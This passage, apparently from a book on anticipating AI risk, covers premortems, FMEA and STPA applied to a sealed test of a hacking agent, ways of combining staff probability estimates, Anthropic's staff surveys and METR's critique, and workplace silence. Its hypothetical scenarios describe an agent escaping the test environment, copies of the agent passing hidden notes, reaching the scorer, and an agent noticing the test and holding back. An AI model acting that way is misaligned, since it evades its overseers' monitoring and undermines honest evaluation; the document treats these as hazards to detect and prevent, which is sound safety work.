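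People may also list causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But people who did a premortem also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely than other participants to act to improve their results. These were individuals working on small personal tasks, so the finding may not apply to engineers with a shared plan. A facilitator can guard against the problem by asking, for each cause, what somebody on the project could have done about it.

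Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the method as a best practice. This suggests that busy project teams will keep using premortems, but a review by enthusiasts cannot replace a controlled comparison.

### A devil's advocate or a real one

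Some managers deal with too much agreement by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever that person privately thinks of it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Real dissent stimulated more original thinking. Devil's advocates could even make matters worse, because people who had listened to one tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Real dissenters also did better than advocates who were known to believe the position they had been assigned.

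A likely explanation is that nobody can change the mind of a devil's advocate. Listeners know she will keep objecting whatever they say, so they wait for the meeting to end. A colleague who sincerely objects may delay the launch or ask awkward questions next week, so people have to work out whether she is right. Nemeth's groups discussed laboratory problems rather than products they had spent a year building, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a company.

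A premortem also involves some pretending, since everyone has to act as if the project had failed. But each person chooses their own causes, so someone with a real objection can list it among them. If the security engineer's list shows that she really expects the test to leak, the team should have her argue that case herself, not a neutral colleague.

### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from a list of components. For each one, the team writes down how it could fail, what would happen if it did, what might cause the failure and what would reveal it. In the common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

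In the sealed test, the components include the firewall, the server from which the agent installs software, the logging system and the alarm. Suppose the team scores a firewall that lets outgoing requests through at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 54. A logging disk that fills up might score 4, 6 and 4, which multiply to 96. The full disk ranks well above the firewall failure because the method treats the scores as if they were measured quantities. Teams should look at the most severe failures first, whatever their product.

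FMEA is more thorough than a premortem. The logging disk probably wouldn't come up in a brainstorm, but it has its own row in the FMEA table, and a test without logs is hard to investigate. FMEA's weakness is that it considers failures one at a time. Campos and colleagues recommend adding fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees, which work forwards from one initial failure. Suppose an agent can escape only if the firewall and a second filter both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of escape is 1% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the same faulty script configures both. Two separate rows in an FMEA would not reveal that shared cause.

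### Tracing control and feedback

Accidents can also happen when every component in a control loop works properly, because of the conditions around the loop. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control (2025)* gives this as a reason to use STPA.

STPA has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, meaning instructions that would create a hazard in some circumstances. Finally, they work out why somebody might give such an instruction, or fail to give a necessary one.

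In the sealed test, the loss is damage to another company and the hazard is an agent able to act on systems outside the test. The on-call responder controls the test and can pause it. She gets information about it through alerts and logs. An instruction can go wrong in four standard ways, shown below for "pause the test."

| How the instruction goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The responder lets the test run while agents pass each other messages |
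| Somebody gives it and it creates a hazard | The pause stops the monitoring tool but leaves some agents running |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The responder pauses the test after an agent has reached the internet |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The team restarts before anyone understands what the agents were doing |

The first and last rows resemble what happened at OpenAI in June and July 2026. In the final step, the team asks why a sensible responder would do these things. The alert may show her the volume of traffic but not what the messages contain. Or a different team may have seen the same behaviour a month earlier without her hearing about it. An FMEA could easily miss both explanations, because the alarm rang and the responder answered it.

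The method can also turn a hazard into a standing requirement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)*, for example, derives the requirement that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company can meet that requirement only if it keeps measuring the model's capabilities, because safeguards that were adequate for one model may be too weak for the next.

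STPA depends on the completeness of its diagram. If the analysts don't know that agents can write to a shared service, they won't draw a line between one agent and another, and careful analysis of the other lines won't reveal the missing one. STPA also takes time and some training, and it doesn't produce probabilities by itself. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Managers would benefit most from a comparison of STPA with a well-run premortem on the same system, which still needs to be done.

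These methods suit different stages of a project. A premortem takes an hour or two and can happen as soon as there is a plan. FMEA requires a list of parts, and STPA requires people who can describe how decisions are really made, including overnight.

### What AI developers do when asked

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford responded with *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, in which they argued that the field relied on a small range of example harms. They wanted researchers to consider the setting in which people would use a system and everyone it might affect, including people who never use it. That advice fits the break-in of July 2026, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and a list of the test's users would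 not have included it.

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers for a 2023 CHI conference paper. The researchers generally agreed that thinking about unintended consequences was important, but rarely did it. They had no formal process for it, and academic incentives favored publishing quickly. At the same conference, Rismani and colleagues presented interviews with 30 industry practitioners, who gave their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The practitioners thought both methods could bring useful structure to assessing social and ethical risks, but would be difficult to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning work. First reactions are weak evidence about a method that takes weeks to learn. In a 2024 study, however, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three kinds of machine-learning system and found that its main steps worked with a few adaptations.

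Newer tools are meant to help teams anticipate problems faster. *AI Mismatches (2025)* presents a way to look for potential harms in an AI concept before anyone builds it. *RiskLens (2026)* describes several other tools. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures might affect different people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and Farsight shows developers incident reports that resemble the application they are building.

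Searching past incidents can miss new kinds of failure. *Dark Speculation (2025)* warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to believe that the past already contains every harm that could occur. A search in the spring of 2026 would probably have found little about hundreds of agents organising an attack on a shared message board. The paper proposes that people and language models write structured stories about failures that have not happened yet.

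In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) reviewed eight studies of earlier tools and found that every tool served individuals rather than teams. They then tested whether language models help teams by running ten workshops with 54 people. Teams listed the effects of an AI system, grouped them and proposed remedies, some with help from a language model and some without. The model improved both the quality of the assessments and participants' experience of the session when teams assessed a chatbot companion, but it did little for quality when they assessed a system that allocates donated kidneys. Participants used the model more for sorting and refining ideas than for coming up with them, and they preferred to call on it themselves.

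A sealed test of a hacking agent is surely closer to kidney allocation than to a chatbot companion, because its important details are specialised and often unpublished. The six people should also work without the model for the first few minutes, because a shared list of generated ideas would make their answers more alike. Govers and colleagues similarly advise that early on the AI should offer only hints, and only when a team is stuck.

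### A premortem for a sealed test

Suppose a company plans to run its hacking test for four days. Two weeks before the test, six people who have read the plan meet for 90 minutes: a reinforcement learning engineer, the evaluation lead, a security engineer, an alignment researcher, a lawyer and a product manager. The facilitator, who has no stake in the test, says, "It is the Monday after the test. The agent got onto the internet and broke into another company's servers. Write down why." They write in silence for ten minutes.

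The reinforcement learning engineer writes that one task was impossible to solve inside the environment, and that training had rewarded the agent for never giving up. The security engineer writes that the software server could forward requests to the outside. The alignment researcher suspects that copies of the agent left each other notes. The lawyer writes that the contract with the testing partner doesn't assign anyone to check that the partner's machines are offline. The evaluation lead worries that the agent could reach the automated scorer. The product manager, who knows nothing about networks, writes that the on-call staff saw an alert on Saturday and explained it away because nobody wanted to lose two days.

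Together they have 24 entries, and merging leaves 13. The software server and the partner's machines should stay separate because they need different repairs, even though both would fit under "network not isolated". A sensible rule is to merge two causes only if the same action would prevent both.

Each person then privately marks the three causes that worry them most, for a total of 18 marks. The software server gets five, the ignored alert four, the impossible task three, the agents' notes two and the partner's machines one. The other eight causes share the remaining three. A cut-off at three marks would drop the notes and the partner's machines, largely because only one or two people in the room know enough to fear them. So the facilitator adds a second rule that keeps any cause on the list if the person who wrote it believes it could produce the accident on its own.

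| Cause | Owner | Warning sign | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software server forwards requests | Security engineer | The server tries to contact an address that is not on the approved list | One such request gets through |
| Staff explain an alert away | Evaluation lead | Someone closes an alert without a second person's agreement | Nobody has explained an alert after 30 minutes |
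| A task is impossible | Reinforcement learning engineer | The agent repeatedly fails to connect to something | The agent probes a service that the task does not require |
| Agents leave each other notes | Alignment researcher | A shared service contains text that no person or task put there | A second agent acts on a note |
| The partner's machines are online | Security engineer | A trial request from those machines gets an answer from the internet | The test does not start until the request fails |

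The lawyer found the last problem but can't inspect a network, so the security engineer is responsible for it. Each stopping condition describes something that the on-call staff can observe, and they have permission to stop the test without calling anyone. The 30-minute limit comes from the rule that OpenAI adopted after its own incident. Before the test begins, the security engineer sends a forbidden request from inside the environment. If no alarm sounds, the staff can't rely on the first warning sign.

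The opening sentence also narrowed the search. Everyone explained how the agent could escape, and hardly anyone considered that it might stay inside, notice the test and hold back, leaving the company with a reassuring but meaningless score. A second round starting from that failure would take only ten minutes.

### When the release date is already fixed

Suppose the same meeting took place the day before the test, with the product launch already announced for the following week. The facilitator would read the same sentence and the same six people would write for ten minutes, but they would know which of their answers anyone could still act on.

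The security engineer knows that replacing the software server would take a week, so she writes "server settings wrong" instead, which somebody can check that afternoon. The reinforcement learning engineer leaves out the impossible task, because finding it would mean going through every task again. In the stopping conditions, "One such request gets through" becomes "confirmed access to another company's systems", which is the accident itself, and the 30-minute limit becomes an instruction to consult the launch manager. By the end every cause has an owner and a remedy, and the file looks as complete as it did in the first version.

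The Alliance for Decision Education, a group that promotes the teaching of decision-making, gives the same warning in its guidance on premortems: teams facing a deadline are more likely to avoid hard truths. The warning is plausible, but it does not rest on an experiment. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) provides some evidence that teams can find problems without changing their plans. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, held premortems early in year-long projects to build a video game. On average they found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams scaled their designs back, even though they had most of a year left. A team with one day left would have far less room to change its plans.

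Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, warn that news of a premortem may leak and weaken support for a plan, and that some participants may use the exercise to water down the plan or drag out the process. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI company close to a launch may be tempted to do the same, and its lawyers may encourage it. But without a written record, on-call staff can't apply the team's stopping conditions, and nobody can establish after an accident whether the team had foreseen it.

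It is best to hold the premortem before anyone announces a launch date. If someone has already announced one, the decision maker can start the meeting by saying whether the test can still be made smaller, whether the launch can go ahead without the riskiest feature, and which findings would change the date. If no finding would change it, the meeting can still improve the alarms and the on-call rota, and the invitation should state this purpose.

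## Combining and weighing insiders' estimates

A premortem produces a list of things that could go wrong. Before going ahead, somebody usually wants to know how likely each one is, and the people on the project will disagree. Suppose five members of the team preparing the sealed test privately estimate the chance that the agent will reach the internet at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

### Five estimates and three averages

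| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five estimates and divide by five | 11.6% |
| Median | Take the middle estimate | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | Convert to odds, multiply, take the fifth root, convert back | 5.7% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 40% becomes 40/60. The five odds multiply to about 0.0000008. The fifth root of that is 0.0604, which converts back to a probability of 0.0604/1.0604, or 5.7%.

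Suppose the company had promised to postpone any test with at least a 10% chance of an escape. It would postpone this test if it used the mean, but run it if it used either of the other methods. The company should therefore choose a method before anyone sees the estimates, because otherwise whoever wants the test to go ahead can choose the method that allows it.

The mean makes sense when people have different theories of how the agent will behave and any of them might be right. If each of the five has a one-in-five chance of holding the correct theory, the chance of an escape is 11.6%. But one person can move the mean a long way. If the highest estimate were 80% instead of 40%, the mean would rise to 19.6%, while the median would stay at 5% and the geometric mean of the odds would rise only to 8%. The median therefore protects the team against a typing error or a colleague who exaggerates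 to get attention, but it also hides the warning of a colleague who has found something terrible.

One argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that a team can update on shared evidence before or after combining its estimates and get the same answer. Suppose everyone learns that the firewall has failed a check and agrees that this triples the odds of an escape. The team can triple each person's odds and then combine them, or combine them first and then triple the result. The ordinary mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the person who said 1% had said 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall from 5.7% to 1.5%, while the ordinary mean would barely change. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the combined estimate zero, whatever the other four people thought.

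None of the averages reveals why the five people disagree, and the reasons can matter more than the choice of average. Imagine that they all began with the same estimate, after which each of them found a separate piece of evidence. Someone who wants to use all the evidence should not average the estimates. She should start with the shared odds and multiply them by the factor by which each person's evidence changed them. With the same five final estimates, the answer depends enormously on where everyone started:

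- from a shared starting estimate of 10%, the combined chance is 0.5%;
- from 5%, it is 9.5%;
- from 2%, it is 82%.

If the starting estimate was 2%, three people have found signs of danger and only one has found anything reassuring, so the combined evidence is alarming even though four of the five estimates are 10% or lower. This calculation assumes that the five pieces of evidence are independent. If all five people read the same log, multiplying the factors counts it five times. Nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether the evidence is independent.

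So the five have to exchange reasons. One way is the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, in which people give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's estimates and reasons, and then estimate again. In the second round, the person who said 40% may explain that she once watched the agent get into a server it was not supposed to reach. Or she may have been estimating the chance that the agent would *try* to reach the internet. Either way, the team learns more than it would from an average. It should give the decision maker the range of estimates and the reasons behind the highest one, along with whatever figure it reports.

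### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Companies can also turn staff beliefs into a finding without asking anyone for an exact probability. Anthropic did this in its system cards, which report a model's test results and the company's judgement of its risks. Anthropic's safety framework had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to argue in writing that it had identified and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. By late 2025 its models were passing most of the automated tests meant to rule out that they had crossed the threshold, so the company relied more on asking its staff.

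In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5. Most were among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work before Anthropic asked them directly whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought the model had crossed that threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Anthropic had decided to count the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. It could therefore have ruled out the threshold even if eight of the 18 had said yes, a result that would have given it little reason to feel reassured.

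The February 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6 carried more weight, because Anthropic (2026) based its finding primarily on it. The company asked 16 technical staff whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. This time it deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But it also recognised that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well.

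Eleven of the 16 said that such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the last five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and the headline result became 0 of 16.

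Even if we accept that result, a sample of 16 is small. If a share p of all technical staff would say yes, the chance that 16 people chosen at random all say no is (1 − p)¹⁶. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

so the 95% upper bound is about 17%. A random sample with no yes answers is therefore compatible with roughly one member of staff in six saying yes. The first round of answers, five out of 16, would give a range of 11% to 59%. These figures describe how many staff would say yes, not how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not choose the 16 at random.

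The formula also assumes that people report what they believe. If something about the survey led half of those who privately thought yes to answer no, the upper bound would double to about 34%. A larger sample would not remove this bias, just as adding more people with correlated errors hardly improves an average. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in Anthropic's use of its own employees for the survey.

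METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises more specific objections, some based on survey questions that Anthropic has not published. The least worrying answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer and the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also noted that the survey's introduction told staff their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and that the table with the key question asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

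METR also learned that one of the five dissenters had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic said this person was clearly answering something different. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not say. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

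The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with those who said yes. Suppose two people on each side had misunderstood the question. The follow-up would remove the two mistaken yes answers but leave the two mistaken no answers, so it can lower the number of yes answers but not raise it. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting everyone, which would have taken 11 more messages.

METR nevertheless agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it let these criticisms through without redactions.

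Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) still had a section of internal survey results. The autonomy section of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) lists no staff survey. By then Anthropic had also changed its threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. The most important evidence on replacement was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also cited internal measures of its research speed, many of them secret, and limited outside testing by METR.

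Daily use by hundreds of colleagues may well be more informative than 16 questionnaires. But readers of the February card could see that five people had at first disagreed, and ask why that changed. When a company reports only that a model "does not seem close", outsiders can't tell whether the staff were unanimous. METR had recommended a larger and more neutral survey, which would have kept the dissent visible.

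### What insiders have said about catastrophe

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the risks of advanced AI. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and published some of their private concerns without naming them or their employers. One person thought their company lacked the means to contain a highly capable system, although it expected to build one soon. Gladstone also asked some technical staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

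Gladstone described these estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, told TIME that the project had become a clearing house for researchers who were not convinced that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Researchers with that worry had more reason to talk to him than their contented colleagues did. A range also gives only the lowest and highest answers, so most of the people asked could have said 5%, or most could have said 19%.

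No such incident happened in 2024, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, since a 20% estimate implies an 80% chance of no incident. If we had initially thought 20% and 1% were equally likely to be correct, one year without an incident would lower our confidence in 20% only from 50% to about 45%.

Two years later, insiders began to give their views under their own names. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. A New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times, reported that employees at several companies followed him in speaking out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, but gave no probability.

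Hubinger gave a minimum, not a point estimate, so he may believe 11% or something much higher. He also works on safety and chose to speak when many worried colleagues were doing so. That doesn't make him wrong, but it means we can't infer from his post what a typical Anthropic employee thinks, because colleagues who put the chance at 0.1% had less reason to announce it that week.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave three groups of respondents different versions of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

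| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some company staff, privately, to Gladstone | An AI incident with global and irreversible effects | The year 2024 | 4% to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| AI authors | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI authors | Humans fail to control AI, causing the same outcome | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
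| AI authors | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |

The estimates cover such different periods that their percentages are hard to compare directly. At a constant yearly rate, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Gladstone's sources gave 4 to 20% for a single year, which would come to 34 to 89% over ten years. Their yearly rate is therefore roughly four to twenty times Hubinger's minimum, even though the original percentages look similar. But they were also estimating a wider event, because an incident can have global and irreversible effects and leave nearly everyone alive.

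In the survey of AI authors, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI was twice that given to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to these outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The same could happen in a company, so a survey team that writes "agent escapes through the software server" should expect a different answer from one that writes "test fails".

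About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and few of them can have had first-hand knowledge of an unreleased frontier model. But they were invited because of what they had published, not because they were worried, so the survey is some evidence that concern about catastrophe is common among AI researchers. We can't tell from it whether people inside the companies are more worried than everyone else, or whether they are right to be.

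### Whether closeness improves judgement

The physicist Richard Feynman's account of the Space Shuttle is the best-known argument for listening to the people nearest the work. He served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, and his account was published as an appendix to its report. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

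NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Averaging an engineer's estimate with a manager's wouldn't have helped much. The mean of the two figures is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 3,100. When only one group has evidence for its estimate, it is better to find out which group that is than to combine the estimates.

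The engineers did not all agree, though. Feynman reported that engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the main engines, gave the lowest estimate of engine failure, 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern that explains part of this. The people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses and so were fairly uncertain about it. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the results were much more certain. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival technology were also uncertain. Uncertainty therefore falls and then rises with distance from the work, and MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough. In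 an AI company, an engineer who has seen the monitoring tool crash is uncertain about it, while an executive who reads that monitoring is "in place" is probably much more certain.

MacKenzie offered the curve as a rough sketch. It describes people's confidence rather than their accuracy, and it doesn't fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the 1990s, found in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that some were so invested in their models that they noticed the flaws less readily than certain scientists who used the results. An AI researcher who has spent a year on a safeguard could easily be slow to notice its flaws for the same reason. Pride in the work and, for many employees, a stake in the company give people near the technology reasons to think well of it.

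METR's experiment on programmers, one source of its doubts about the staff survey, is a more direct test. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so they were wrong about the direction of the effect even when judging work they had just done. Outside experts in economics and machine learning made worse forecasts, predicting that the tools would save nearly 40% of the time.

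AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to their effect today. The lesson about self-assessment probably still applies, and it complicates the criticism of Anthropic's survey. The survey's wording may have led staff to understate what the model could do, but their impressions of their own productivity may have led them to overstate it. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

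People who know the field also have a better record of forecasting AI progress, though not by a reassuring margin. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. When the institute scored the forecasts in 2025, AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. Across four questions about AI test results, the AI specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. For example, the specialists had given a 9% chance, and the superforecasters 2%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Four related questions can't establish how good either group is, because one unexpectedly fast year would have made all four forecasts less accurate.

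Some forecasts from inside the companies are impossible to score. In February 2026 Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. "Near future" has no date, and "could" makes the claim hard to refute. Anthropic had also replaced the threshold by September. If it had recorded a probability, a date and an exact test, its researchers could now check how accurate their forecast was.

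Roger Cooke's classical model, a method from engineering risk analysis, deliberately builds a record of each expert's accuracy. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn, and those who do well receive more weight on the questions that matter. AI companies have plenty of suitable test questions. Staff could estimate how likely it is that next week's test will need a restart, that a monitor will catch a planted violation, or that a new model will try to get round a blocked connection.

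The Brier score is a common way to grade these forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the agent in the sealed test escapes, the person who said 40% scores 0.36 and the person who said 1% scores 0.98. If it stays inside, they score 0.16 and 0.0001. A single test mostly favors whoever happened to give the actual outcome a higher probability, so the company needs dozens of forecasts from each person before it changes the weight it gives anyone's estimates.

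Weighting estimates by track record works for failures that happen often enough to count. It helps much less with catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved bore little relation to how likely they thought human extinction was. If an engineer has predicted weekly test results well, that is a reason to trust her prediction for the following week, but only a weak reason to trust her estimate of extinction risk, whether that estimate is high or low.

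## Getting people to say what they think

Surveys, premortems and averaged estimates all depend on people reporting what they believe. Researchers call it voice when someone tells a person at work about a problem, and silence when someone knowingly withholds it. An engineer who never noticed that an alarm was broken isn't silent in this sense, and encouraging her to speak up won't help.

### Four reasons for keeping quiet

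Suppose an evaluation engineer knows that the alarm for the sealed test failed twice last week, and says nothing at the planning meeting. She could have any of four reasons:

- she expects her manager to hold it against her;
- she thinks nobody would fix the alarm anyway;
- a friend built the alarm and she doesn't want to embarrass him;
- everyone else looks relaxed, so she assumes that she is the only one who is worried, although several of them are thinking the same thing.

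Psychologists call the last situation pluralistic ignorance. The right response depends on why someone is keeping quiet. If the engineer thinks nobody would fix the alarm, a promise not to punish her won't get her to speak up. If she is protecting a friend, she may keep quiet even at a company that has never punished anyone.

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) offers a theory of why people throughout an organisation, not just a few timid ones, withhold information about problems. Morrison and Milliken explain it more briefly in *Sounds of Silence*. Some managers fear criticism from their staff, and also assume that staff are self-interested, that senior management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers rarely ask for opinions and react badly when they get one. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. They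 may overestimate the danger, because much of what they know is second-hand. If somebody objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may assume the objection was the reason, whether or not it was.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Their reasons were consequences they feared or expected, and most people gave more than one.

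| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| A bad name, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| No change | 25% |
| Loss of a job, promotion or other retaliation | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

More people mentioned a bad reputation than formal retaliation. The two are connected, because someone known as a troublemaker may lose the cooperation she needs to do her job well. Loyalty is also hard to separate from self-interest. One man kept quiet to protect a predecessor who was about to retire, while another didn't want to offend a partner who gave him useful information.

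The interviews give less support to pluralistic ignorance. Most of the 34 people who had kept quiet didn't believe they were alone. Of these 34, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uneasy about raising it, and could give some reason for thinking so, such as a private remark. Their managers may have been mistaken instead, since Morrison and Milliken warn that leaders can take silence for consensus. Pluralistic ignorance seems more likely where people don't discuss a problem even in private, for example because the project is secret or the team has just met.

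Some people stay silent without weighing the consequences of speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that these beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. An engineer might assume, for instance, that nobody corrects a manager in front of the manager's boss. She could have learned this in her first job, so a new manager who welcomes correction will have to say so, probably more than once.

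### Psychological safety

Two teams in the same building can differ greatly in how freely their members speak. In a study of hospital teams by the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson, one nurse said that mistakes with toxic drugs were serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team in the same hospital said that people who made mistakes "get put on trial".

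Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, meaning members are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. This behaviour accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance. A team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety.

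The last result is a useful warning for companies that hire very confident people. However, Edmondson compared existing teams, and success may also make people feel safe, so her study can't establish that making a team feel safer would improve its work.

Psychological safety is different from closeness. Edmondson points to research in which close-knit groups were less willing to disagree. Members of a team that shares a mission, works late and spends weekends together may enjoy belonging to it and, for that reason, hate to tell one another that a safeguard doesn't work.

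### How one person can silence nine others

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how people decide whether to join a riot, and it also applies to meetings. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten people are worried about a launch, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

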